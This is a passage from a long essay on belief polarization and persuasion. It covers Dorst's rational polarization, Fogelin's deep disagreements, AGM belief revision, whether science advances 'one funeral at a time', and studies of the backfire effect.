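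Kelly accepts that Martin should make this kind of correction if he knows about the habit. Someone who hears only bad things about a man may reasonably dislike him, but not after learning that her informant has left out everything good. Likewise, people who know that they scrutinize unwelcome evidence more closely should be less confident in the beliefs that have probably benefited. Kelly's defence therefore no longer works for anyone who has read about the experiments. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes Kelly to be committed to the view that selective scrutiny is rational. Kelly is more guarded, because he treats how long to spend on an argument as a practical question, which can depend on whether one has a flight to catch, and separates it from what to believe afterwards.

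### Predicting your own change of mind

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) tries to defend people who can predict how their own opinions will change. One example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between graduate school at Oxford and at Harvard. Most Oxford students accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, and most Harvard students rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could have predicted which one he would form at either place. Dorst could similarly predict that he would turn against guns at a liberal university, and that an old friend in a conservative town would come to favour them.

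On the usual Bayesian account, the averaging principle means that a rational person can't expect new evidence to shift her beliefs, on average, in a particular direction. In Jern and colleagues' models, which obey this rule, an outsider who knows what evidence is coming can predict that two people will polarize, but the people themselves can't. If the usual account is right, Cohen and Dorst changed their minds irrationally.

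Dorst argues that the rule fails when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person should be unsure how to respond to it. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether some letters and blanks, such as P?A?ET, can make a word. A coin has landed heads if they can and tails if they can't. If she sees "planet", she knows that she should be certain of heads, but if she sees nothing, she can't tell whether there is no word or she is missing an obvious one.

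Suppose half the puzzles have a word, and Haley finds half of those words. The usual account and Dorst's agree about two of the three cases:

| | How often | Her confidence in a word (usual account) | Her confidence in a word (Dorst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word but she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

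Dorst thinks that when someone misses a word, the letters often still look as if they ought to make something. Haley can therefore reasonably be more confident that there was a word in those cases, though she can't be sure that she is responding to a real clue. Her answers are never less accurate than on the usual account, and sometimes more so, yet she can expect her confidence in heads to rise from 50% to 58%. Someone whose puzzles had words only when the coin landed tails could expect their confidence in heads to fall.

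In Dorst's experiment, people in Haley's position averaged 57.7% confidence in heads, and people in the opposite position averaged 36.3%. The gap was much smaller in a comparison group who saw marbles drawn from urns, where the evidence could be weak but not ambiguous. This shows that ambiguous puzzles can make people's opinions diverge, but not that the participants were rational to change their opinions in this way.

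Dorst thinks that looking for a flaw in a study is like looking for a word. If Martin finds one, he knows how to interpret it, but if he doesn't, he may wonder whether he missed one. He is also better at finding flaws in arguments against his own views, so when he has to choose which arguments to check, checking those may be the best use of his time. Dorst concludes that Martin can knowingly choose the most informative check each time and still predict that his views will become more extreme.

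To get large changes from these small ones, Dorst has Haley solve a long series of puzzles, each about a separate coin. As her average confidence rises to 58%, she becomes almost certain that more than half the coins landed heads. She could have predicted this at the start, when she gave that outcome at most a 50% chance. Dorst admits that Haley can't regard the whole series as an improvement. He also has to assume that she forgets the letters after each puzzle, and to count an update as rational if it is expected to improve her accuracy on the questions she cares about, even if it doesn't on others.

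*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on an online forum, defends the usual account, in which Haley learns only whether she has found a word. If she hasn't, she should be 33% confident, and the drift disappears. Dorst replies that this standard objection leaves out the most obvious feature of the puzzle, which is that people can more easily tell how to interpret their evidence when they have found a word than when they haven't.

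Even if Dorst is right about single puzzles, Haley can judge the whole series more easily by counting. If she found words in 25 of 100 puzzles, and knows that she usually finds half of those that exist, then about 50 coins landed heads. This estimate doesn't depend on how she judged the unsolved puzzles, whereas Dorst says that she can't correct her rising confidence without assuming that she judged them rationally. Someone whose opinion of guns comes from thousands of half-remembered news stories has nothing so easy to count. Dorst's argument is therefore more plausible as an account of how sensible people's opinions drift apart in everyday life than as a defence of someone who could easily check theirs.

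### Conceding a point first

If people resist arguments because of their background beliefs, a persuader might do better to start with those beliefs. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia propose a simple model of this in *Change My View*, a companion to their paper on the same debates. The model has a piece of evidence, a background belief that the evidence bears on, and a target claim that depends on the background belief. Two people agree about how the three are connected, but start with different confidence in the background belief. In this model, their gap on the target claim always equals their gap on the background belief multiplied by a constant. Freeborn and colleagues infer that narrowing the gap on the background belief before the evidence arrives must reduce the later disagreement in proportion.

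It does usually reduce it, but not in proportion. Suppose Martin is 20% sure that the neighbouring state's crime figures are reliable, and his friend is 90% sure. There is a 90% chance that murders stayed flat if the figures are reliable, and a 10% chance if they aren't. An audit then finds no problems with the figures, which is four times as likely if they are reliable as if they aren't. The table shows how sure each man would then be that murders stayed flat.

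| Before the audit | Friend afterwards | Martin afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend trusts the figures 90%, Martin 20% | 87.8% | 50.0% | 37.8 points |
| Martin's trust rises to 55% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 11.4 points |
| Friend's trust falls to 55% | 76.4% | 50.0% | 26.4 points |

In each of the last two rows, one man halves the gap in their trust before the audit. This reduces their later disagreement by 70% if Martin moves and by 30% if his friend does. When the friend moves, Martin ends up exactly where he would have been anyway, so they disagree less only because the friend has moved towards him. A concession can persuade Martin only by changing one of his own background beliefs, perhaps by making him think that his friend is fair-minded, and the model doesn't include that step.

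The model also can't explain people who move in opposite directions. The audit makes both men trust the figures more, so both become surer that murders stayed flat. Jern and colleagues note that opposite movement is impossible in a model with this structure when the background belief has only two possible values, as it does here. Under the model, a gap might widen because one side moved further, but Democrats couldn't move towards Ford while Republicans moved towards Kavanaugh. Explaining that requires something like the source whose honesty the two hearers judged differently.

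Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 discussions, containing 293,297 comments from 34,911 people, on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. When a reply changes the original poster's mind, the poster awards it a badge called a delta. The researchers had a language model read each discussion up to a random point and estimate the chance that a delta would follow. A separate process, also run mostly by language models, labelled the replies for ten kinds of strategy. The researchers then tested whether these labels helped predict deltas after accounting for the forecasts.

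| Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | below 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Emotional appeals | +0.02 | 0.805 |
| Setting boundaries and limits | −0.10 | 0.519 |
| Reframing and redefining | −0.11 | 0.086 |
| Offering alternative perspectives | −0.14 | 0.157 |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
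| Challenging assumptions | −0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Deflecting | −0.48 | below 0.001 |

A positive figure means deltas were more likely when a reply used the strategy. Each strategy's effect in this analysis depends on the forecast, so +0.86 doesn't correspond to any single change in the odds. Concession and empathy were the only strategies clearly associated with success, and logical reasoning was associated with slightly less success.

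In one discussion, someone argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. An unsuccessful reply began by saying he had left out happiness. A successful one agreed with him up to a point, then argued that once a person is comfortable, extra money matters less than enjoying the work. Freeborn and colleagues attribute the second reply's success to its concession. But that reply also made a more precise argument, and it might have succeeded without the concession.

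The same problem affects the whole study, because nobody assigned the strategies at random. People may concede more when they already half agree with the original post, or when the topic is one where people change their minds easily. Freeborn and colleagues did not control for topic, reply length or the reply's place in the discussion. They admit that politeness could explain part of the result, but doubt that it explains everything, because appeals to credibility should then have worked better than they did.

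The labels are also uncertain. The researchers informally checked 200 replies and thought the labels for concession and challenge looked right, but those for empathy were somewhat less reliable. They warn that "logical reasoning" may include replies that mention evidence without using it well. They expect labelling errors to hide real effects rather than create false ones. That holds if the errors are random, but not if the language model tended to apply the concession label to replies that were persuasive for other reasons.

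Even after adjustment, the forecasts did slightly worse than the reference forecast. Their skill scores were −0.030 for the larger language model and −0.022 for the smaller one, where zero would mean doing equally well. The strategy labels improved on these forecasts, but that is not very impressive when the forecasts were so poor. The study gives some reason to think that conceding a point helps, at least among people who have asked others to change their minds. The −0.16 does not show that evidence puts people off.

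### Refusing to be moved

Some people resist opposing arguments as a matter of policy. Kelly recalls a story by the philosopher C. S. Peirce, whose friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies turned him against free trade. Peirce agreed that free trade was right, so the friend saw no reason for him to risk being misled.

The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this attitude into a puzzle, now called the dogmatism paradox. If the death penalty deters murder, then any evidence that it doesn't must be misleading. Someone who justifiably believes that it deters murder can therefore infer that any evidence against his belief is misleading. Misleading evidence should surely be ignored, so it seems he may ignore all future evidence against his belief.

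Gilbert Harman answers that evidence can take away the justification for ignoring it. Martin may now be justified in thinking that any evidence against deterrence would be misleading. But once he meets some, he may no longer be justified in believing in deterrence, and then he has no grounds for calling the evidence misleading. In his first conversation, Martin started out 95% sure of deterrence, and so 95% sure that evidence against it would mislead him. His friend's remark lowered his confidence in deterrence to 90%, which left him only 90% sure that the remark was misleading.

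Kelly adds that a dogmatist's beliefs would depend on luck. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, he would side with whichever one he happened to consult first. Kelly uses the same argument against Lord, Ross and Lepper's suggestion that people may reasonably give more credence to studies that fit their well-founded beliefs. This seems too strict. The objection holds against someone who discounts later studies and never reassesses the earlier ones. But a person who follows Bayes' rule can doubt a surprising study and still reach the same conclusion whatever order she reads the studies in, because each new study also changes how far she trusts the earlier ones.

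Harman's answer leaves open how much an argument should move someone who can't find anything wrong with it. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that sometimes it shouldn't move her at all. She may know that the conclusion is false even though every step looks compelling, and then she shouldn't be open to persuasion. Kelly makes a similar point about Zeno, the ancient philosopher who argued that nothing moves. His listeners were right to keep believing in motion, even though they almost certainly lacked the mathematics to explain where he went wrong.

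The blogger Scott Alexander argues that resisting a convincing argument can be rational even when the belief it challenges is less secure than the belief that things move. He calls this policy "epistemic learned helplessness". He describes reading books of crank ancient history and finding them convincing, then finding the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this subject and was better off sticking with what most experts thought.

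This is a sound use of Bayes' rule. Alexander learns from such a book only that its argument seems good to him. If arguments for true theories seem good to him 90% of the time and arguments for false ones 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is barely above 1. He should then raise his probability for a theory from 5% to just 5.6%. In a subject where arguments for false theories seem good to him only 10% of the time, he should raise it to 32%. The justification for discounting clever arguments is therefore stronger in subjects where the hearer is more easily fooled.

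The same reasoning should also weaken arguments that a person likes, and someone who applies it only when he is losing an argument is just protecting his belief. If Martin can't judge statistics about murder, he can't rely on the statistics that first convinced him of deterrence either. Alexander falls back on expert opinion, but Martin would be falling back on his own 95% confidence, and he needs some other reason to start there.

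To be rational, someone who resists arguments must also be able to lose confidence in his belief. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green. No background beliefs could make that rational, since he expects every possible result to raise his confidence. Martin makes the gambler's mistake if he takes a weak objection as proof that the other side has no case, and a strong one as proof that it employs clever liars. To avoid this, he could say in advance what would lower his confidence, such as a study by researchers he already trusts, and then read it.

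Reading an argument is important even for someone who resists it, because distrust can keep people from hearing what would correct it. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* argues that when misinformation is widespread, keeping to like-minded company may be a person's best defence against it. That could well be true if the company is reliable. But people who have chosen badly will feel just as well defended, and will have stopped listening to those most likely to point out the mistake.

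## The view that argument works only from shared starting points

Martin and his friend disagree about deterrence, but both trust the official count of murders and think a neighbouring state makes a fair comparison. The friend's remark moved Martin because Martin already accepted both points. If he thought that only scripture could settle how to punish murderers, the neighbouring state's murder rate would give him no reason to reconsider.

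### What arguing takes for granted

*The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985) begins with a small argument about shopping. A man says he is taking a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion wants to leave the supermarket until last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. He says the traffic that way is terrible at this hour, and she replies that it's Saturday. Such short remarks can settle the matter because both people know the local roads and prefer their fish fresh and their ice cream frozen, so neither has to mention these things.

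Fogelin calls an argument normal when it takes place against a background like this, which must include agreed ways of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up. If one asked why anyone should trust record books, the other would dismiss the question rather than try to answer it. Even accusations of bad reasoning depend on common ground. To call someone pig-headed is to say that he is clinging to a view despite reasons that ought to persuade him, given what he accepts.

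Fogelin concludes that the less of this background people share, the less possible it is for them to argue. He thinks people who share too little of it not only fail to agree but are no longer really arguing, even if they still use words like "prove". He calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between the principles people argue from, and he thinks no rational procedure can resolve such a disagreement.

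Fogelin's main example is affirmative action quotas. Opponents object that quotas help some people who never suffered from prejudice and disadvantage others who never gained from it. Supporters can accept this and reply that the white majority mistreated black people as a group, so one group now has a just claim against the other. Even if both sides agree on every historical fact and statistic, they still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims or only individuals can, and Fogelin admits he doesn't see how anyone could settle this.

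In his other example, abortion, the starting points are partly religious. Two people can agree on when a fetus's heart starts to beat, and even on the sanctity of human life, but disagree about whether a fetus has the moral status of a person. One may believe that an immortal soul enters the fertilized egg around the time of conception. They can discuss this belief openly, but the reasons for it involve revelation, faith and a whole religious tradition, none of which the other person accepts either.

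Fogelin doesn't claim that deep disagreements are common. A furious or endless dispute may be shallow, because one side is being stubborn. He also thinks that people who disagree deeply on one subject can argue well about others. For example, someone who believes that conserving natural resources is impious because the second coming is imminent may still be an expert on short-term leases.

### Hinges, webs and paradigms

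Fogelin credits his thesis to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote the notes published as *On Certainty* shortly before his death in 1951. Wittgenstein observed that we can doubt some things only if we don't doubt others. He compared the beliefs we don't doubt to the hinges on which a door turns. A historian checking the date of a battle doesn't ask whether the earth existed a thousand years ago. If she did, no document could help her, since she would have as much reason to doubt the document. Philosophers now call such beliefs hinge propositions.

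Wittgenstein imagined meeting people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. He thought we would give them reasons, but that the reasons would run out, and "at the end of reasons comes persuasion". His example was missionaries converting people. He thought hinges could change, unlike a credence of 1, which stays fixed. He compared hinges to a riverbed, which guides the water but slowly shifts, and is made partly of rock and partly of sand.

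In his 1951 essay *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine described our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. The belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street is near the edge, and the laws of physics, mathematics and logic are near the centre. When an observation conflicts with the web, a person has to change something, but many different changes would restore the fit. The physicists who withheld judgement on OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos were protecting beliefs near the centre. Quine thought that even logic was open to revision, and mentioned a proposal to drop one of its laws to simplify quantum mechanics. If he was right, depth is a matter of degree and evidence can in principle overturn any belief, which is a less pessimistic view than Fogelin's.

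Thomas Kuhn applied similar ideas to the history of science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He held that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework of theories, model solutions and standards. Scientists with different paradigms may disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them. For example, many of Newton's critics thought he had not explained gravity, because he gave no mechanism by which one body could pull on another across empty space, while his followers came to accept his theory without one. Kuhn wrote that each side's argument is circular, because it uses its own paradigm to defend that paradigm, and he compared changing sides to a religious conversion.

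### Which belief gives way

Logicians have found a precise way to represent how deep a belief is. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief revision now known by their initials, AGM. In this theory, a person either accepts a claim or doesn't, and she accepts everything that follows from what she accepts. When she learns something that contradicts her beliefs, she gives up enough of them to make the rest consistent with it, then adds it. Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs she should give up.

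Gärdenfors and Makinson therefore ranked beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly how reluctant a person is to give them up. When two beliefs conflict, the person gives up the less entrenched one. Under their rules, a belief can't be more entrenched than one of its consequences, because the person can't give up the consequence and keep the belief that implies it. The belief that two things are both true is as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two, since giving up either one means giving up the belief that both are true.

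Suppose Ruth and Daniel go to the same church and share two beliefs:

- The earth is a few thousand years old, as a literal reading of Genesis implies.
- Radiometric dating, which estimates a rock's age from radioactive decay, is reliable.

They then learn, from someone they both trust, that radiometric dating puts some rocks at about four billion years old. They can't accept this and keep both of their old beliefs.

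| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| More entrenched | The dating method | The literal reading |
| Gives up | The literal reading | The dating method |
| Now thinks the earth is | Billions of years old | Thousands of years old |

Before the news, Ruth and Daniel agreed about everything in the example, including the age of the earth. Both accepted the same new fact without breaking any of the theory's rules, but they then disagreed because they had differed all along in which belief they would give up first.

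Something similar happens with degrees of confidence. Suppose Ruth starts out 99% sure of the dating method and 90% sure of the literal reading, and treats the two as independent. Once she accepts that they can't both be right, she is 91% sure of the dating method and only 8% sure of the literal reading. If Daniel starts with the two figures reversed, he ends up 8% sure of the dating method and 91% sure of the literal reading. Their gap on each claim has grown from nine points to 83.

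In its original form, the AGM theory can't represent Daniel refusing to believe that anyone had obtained such a date, because it treats every new claim as accepted. The theory also doesn't explain where a ranking of beliefs comes from or whether one ranking is more reasonable than another. Fogelin would expect argument to fail here, since Ruth would have to persuade Daniel to trust the dating method over Genesis, and her reasons would probably come from the science he has just demoted. It is encouraging, though, that Ruth herself gave up a religious belief because it conflicted with something else she already believed.

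### Finding premises elsewhere

Lugg (1986) replies to Fogelin in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic: No Cause for Alarm*. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin, against Lugg, that some disagreements are too deep to resolve rationally. But he thinks such a disagreement can be about a single proposition rather than a whole system of beliefs. If so, two people may be unable to resolve one point and still share nearly all their other beliefs, which gives them a lot to argue from.

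Quotas are a good example. In a footnote, Fogelin says that in his experience everyone sees some force in the arguments against quotas that appeal to individual rights, while many see little force in the appeal to group rights. So both sides share the premise that it matters how a policy treats individuals. A supporter could argue from it that most of the people a quota helps have suffered from prejudice, and that any more precise scheme would miss too many of them. An opponent could check these claims and might come to accept a quota, which would settle what to do but leave open the philosophical question of whether groups have moral claims.

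A critic can also argue from premises that only the other person holds. For about two weeks after conception, an embryo can split into identical twins. Someone who believes that each person has one indivisible soul, present from conception, has to explain where the second twin's soul comes from. Norman Ford, a Catholic priest, argued partly from twinning in *When Did I Begin?* (1988) that a human individual doesn't exist until about two weeks after conception. Other Catholics have disputed this, and a believer might reply that a new soul arrives when the embryo splits. But this is still an argument, and an atheist could make it without believing in souls. Phillips similarly denies in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument* (2008) that people need a common framework of background beliefs to argue fruitfully. For the twinning argument to work, the believer has to care whether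 her beliefs are consistent, and the critic has to understand them.

This kind of argument can make a framework more consistent without bringing it any closer to the critic's. If Daniel's beliefs about Genesis fit together, Ruth will find no contradiction to point out, even if she thinks they are false.

Another reply is that a disagreement can be resolved without either side winning. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, rejects Fogelin's claim that deep disagreements can't be rationally resolved. If neither side has a reason for its starting point that the other couldn't match, perhaps both should suspend judgement. They would then have stopped disagreeing for a good reason. The AGM theory also allows for this, since someone who found Genesis and the dating method equally hard to give up might have to drop both and have no opinion on the earth's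 age.

Henderson (2020) thinks that Feldman's reply depends on a particular interpretation of Fogelin, and that Fogelin can also be read as mainly concerned with the role of common ground. On that reading, suspending judgement doesn't fully answer Fogelin, because people who disagree about what counts as a good reason may also disagree about whether their reasons are evenly matched. Suspending judgement is also of limited use to someone who has to decide whether to have an abortion.

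The philosopher Larry Wright separates two claims in Fogelin's paper, that argument can't resolve some disputes and that no rational means can. The first could be true even if the second is false. A man who has always dismissed a religion might live among its followers for a year and come to see sense in it, without anyone giving him an argument. Whether his change of mind was rational would depend on what he learned there.

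Finally, people may be able to replace a framework in stages. Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others, and Quine often repeated the comparison. In *Science and Values* (1984), Larry Laudan argued against Kuhn that scientists rarely change their theories, methods and aims all at once, so they can use whatever they still share to argue about the rest. In the eighteenth century, for example, many scientists officially distrusted theories about things nobody could observe, but they relaxed this standard when some of those theories explained a great deal. Anyone who compares only the beginning and end of such a process will see two frameworks with little in common, and may wrongly conclude that no argument could have led from one to the other.

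Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, also thinks reason can help resolve deep disagreements, and takes most of his cases from Wittgenstein. These replies make it hard to maintain that deep disagreement always rules out argument. But two people may still lack enough common ground to argue from, and Fogelin's claim requires only that this happens in some cases.

### Kuhn's reply to his critics

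The philosopher Imre Lakatos complained that Kuhn had reduced scientific revolutions to mob psychology. Kuhn thought this was a misreading. In his 1973 lecture *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, he listed five standards that scientists use to judge a theory, whichever paradigm they work in: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in suggesting new research. He held that these guide a scientist's choice without dictating it, because two people can share all five and still apply or weigh them differently.

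When Copernicus proposed that the earth goes round the sun, his system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's older one. It explained more simply why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but it was no easier to calculate with. It also conflicted with the accepted physics of falling bodies. A sensible astronomer could have chosen either system.

Kuhn thought that science benefits from this kind of disagreement. If everyone dropped an old theory as soon as it ran into problems, nobody would find out whether those problems could be solved. Nobody would develop new theories far enough to test them, either, if everyone waited for proof before working on them. Kuhn thought scientists could have good reasons to prefer one paradigm to another, even though they couldn't prove it was better, and that more scientists change sides as those reasons accumulate.

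### Whether science has to wait for funerals

The physicist Max Planck was more pessimistic. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and younger scientists grow up with it, not because the opponents are persuaded. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time." If he was right, a new framework spreads mainly as younger scientists replace its opponents, and older scientists should be the last to accept it.

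Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, describe the evidence as generally mixed. The best-known counterexample is plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of large moving plates. Most geologists had long assumed that the continents didn't move, and in the 1920s they fiercely rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that continents drift. Peter Messeri studied 96 North American earth scientists who were active when opinion changed in the 1960s. The few who had started working with the idea of a moving crust by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. Strong new evidence from the sea floor, magnetism and earthquakes arrived in 1966 and 1967, and by the early 1970s most earth scientists had accepted the theory.

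That was far too quick to be explained by opponents dying. Sobchuk and Beheim suggest that older scientists accepted the new view first because they had more secure jobs. If so, some younger ones may have been persuaded before they dared to say so, and Messeri could date only what they published. The geologists also shared a lot, including instruments and ideas about measurement, so they may never have disagreed deeply in Fogelin's sense. But they abandoned a basic assumption of their field within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Kuhn's talk of conversion.

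The reception of Darwin's theory supports Planck's claim slightly better. David Hull and two colleagues found that among British scientists who had accepted evolution by 1869, ten years after *On the Origin of Species*, age made almost no difference to how soon they accepted it. The small minority who had still not accepted it were almost ten years older on average. Even Planck's own experience, the slow reception of his early work on heat, is a poor example of his claim. Messeri notes that the work was accepted in little more than ten years, with help from Ludwig Boltzmann, who was 14 years older than Planck.

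In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a leading scientist died, that person's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while other scientists published about 9% more. The total number of papers held steady or rose slightly, although Sobchuk and Beheim describe this as subfields collapsing. The additional papers came mainly from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers drew on newer ideas and mostly didn't cite the dead scientist. Many were influential, and the number in the top 1% for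 citations rose by about 38%.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had deliberately excluded outsiders. Only three of the 452 had served in their last five years on the main government panels that award grants, and only three had edited journals. The prospect of challenging someone so eminent seems to have deterred outsiders. Fewer outsiders entered the field when the dead scientist's collaborators held influential positions, though the evidence for this is weaker.

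This supports Planck's observation that a death can open up a field, but it is little evidence about persuasion. Nobody measured what any of these scientists believed or whether they had rejected a good argument. As far as anyone knows, the outsiders hadn't changed their minds about the subfield's questions. They had moved their work there from elsewhere, without publishing more overall. Azoulay and colleagues chose the life sciences because researchers there had shared a basic framework for decades, and they found that the newcomers rarely overturned it, so their study can't show whether argument works between people with different frameworks. It suggests that an argument may fail to spread because the people who could make it stay away.

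*New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a larger study, published in *Science* in May 2026, of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. As they grew older, they became more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways and less likely to write papers that displaced earlier work. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that the paper a scientist cited most often had typically appeared two years before the scientist's own first publication. James Evans, one of the researchers, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

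The citations alone don't justify such a strong claim. With each year of a scientist's career, the average age of the work they cited rose by about one month. It would have risen by twelve months if they had kept citing the same papers, so on average they kept up with most new work. A scientist can also accept a new theory and still cite an old favourite. The study did find that older reviewers led younger authors to cite older work, which is one way for ideas to persist without anyone being persuaded.

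To test Planck's claim properly, researchers need to separate the effect of people changing their minds from the effects of people leaving and new people arriving. Sobchuk and Beheim did this for the subjects of English-language novels published between 1850 and 1940. They attributed 43% of the change to authors switching subjects, 38% to new authors arriving and 19% to old ones stopping. They also cite Beheim's earlier study of the board game Go, which found that a popular opening move spread mainly because existing players took it up.

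Novelists who change subject aren't changing a belief, so these figures can't be applied to science. But Sobchuk and Beheim's explanation for the difference may apply more widely. A Go player who sticks with a bad opening soon learns that it's bad by losing games, whereas a novelist can ignore bad reviews for a whole career. Sobchuk and Beheim expect science to fall in between. Martin's position is more like the novelist's, because nothing happens to him if he is wrong about deterrence.

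## Do people move towards unwelcome evidence or away from it?

If Martin is wrong about deterrence, he won't learn it from his own life, so he depends on other people for the evidence. The four positions differ on how he will respond to it. If reasons add up, each piece of counter-evidence should make him a little less sure. If he reasons to protect his belief, we should expect him to move less than the evidence warrants, and on the boldest version of that view, he will end up surer than he began. Those who think resistance is often rational expect him to move away from the evidence only if he has a particular reason to, such as distrust of the source. And if he and his friend don't agree on what would count as evidence, we should expect him not to move at all.

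Researchers have looked hardest for the boldest prediction, that unwelcome evidence will backfire.

### A correction that seemed to backfire

The best-known case comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article. It quoted President Bush defending the invasion of Iraq by saying that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the article added that an official investigation had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion.

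Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction, compared with 64% of those who read one. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 22% and 13%. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people who argue hard enough against unwelcome news can end up with more reasons for their view than they had before. They add that conservatives who merely distrusted the press should have ignored the correction. But someone who saw the press as a hostile source could reasonably have become more confident that the weapons existed after reading it.

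The percentages are possible only if 14 or fewer conservatives read the correction, and about four people account for the whole difference. Still, an analysis of all 130 students, using each student's exact place on a seven-point political scale, found that the pattern was unlikely to be due to chance.

The question was also odd. It asked students how far they agreed that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles, but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. A student might take from the correction only that nobody found any weapons, which is consistent with that claim.

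| | Before the correction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons and the troops found them | 50% | 0% |
| Iraq had weapons but hid or destroyed them | 30% | 60% |
| Iraq had no weapons | 20% | 40% |

Her confidence in the questionnaire statement has doubled, so she would count as a case of backfire, even though her confidence that Iraq had weapons has fallen from 80% to 60%. Nobody knows whether any student reasoned like this, and the real correction went further than she noticed.

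The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment with a simpler article and a simpler question. This time the correction made conservatives more likely to say that Iraq had no weapons. The wording may explain the difference, or, as they suggest, conservatives may have come to care less about the war or followed the Bush administration in giving other reasons for it. In the same round, a correction about whether tax cuts raise government revenue seemed to backfire among conservatives. Labeling the articles as from the New York Times or Fox News made no detectable difference, which is surprising if distrust of the source was the cause.

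### Looking for backfire elsewhere

Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. None of the corrections backfired, though Wood and Porter had deliberately chosen polarized issues. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), the corrections had a significant effect on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

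An earlier version of the work, which Poynter (2016) describes, covered 36 topics and found backfire on only one, Iraqi weapons. The backfire appeared with a complicated wording but not with a simpler one. Two separate teams found this pattern, so the wording seems likely to have produced at least part of the original effect. *Processing political misinformation*, which tested corrections of political claims in two experiments, also found no backfire among people whose politics conflicted with the corrections.

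A correction usually concerns one checkable fact, but Guess and Coppock tested whether broader evidence and arguments about policy backfire. In one of their three experiments, about 1,170 people each watched two short videos about the minimum wage, then said what it should be. The table compares people who saw two videos on the same side with people who saw one on each side, after adjusting for their earlier views.

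| Earlier view of a higher minimum wage | After two videos in favour | After two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Moderates | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

Every group moved towards the view its videos argued for, and every figure except the first met the usual standard for statistical significance. Supporters moved furthest when they heard the case against their own view.

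They also ran a new version of Lord, Ross and Lepper's death penalty study. People who read two studies finding that the death penalty deterred crime ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than people who read two studies finding the opposite. The difference was similar for supporters of the death penalty (0.96 points) and opponents (1.02 points). The evidence had a less even effect on attitudes to the death penalty itself, about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. This is what one would expect if opponents object to executions for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

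The third experiment, on gun control, began less than two weeks after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando and used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Most of its effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In the clearest one, evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by seven or eight percentage points among people who had previously favoured them.

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information. This is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people answered more than one question and only 11 of the estimates were statistically significant. But it is still strong evidence against the idea that backfire is the normal response.

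Nyhan has come to a similar view, arguing in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that later researchers and journalists made too much of the 2010 result, and that corrections typically make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. False beliefs survive for other reasons, including steady cues from politicians and the media. He therefore thinks it would help more to stop false claims from becoming tied to group identities than to keep giving the public information.

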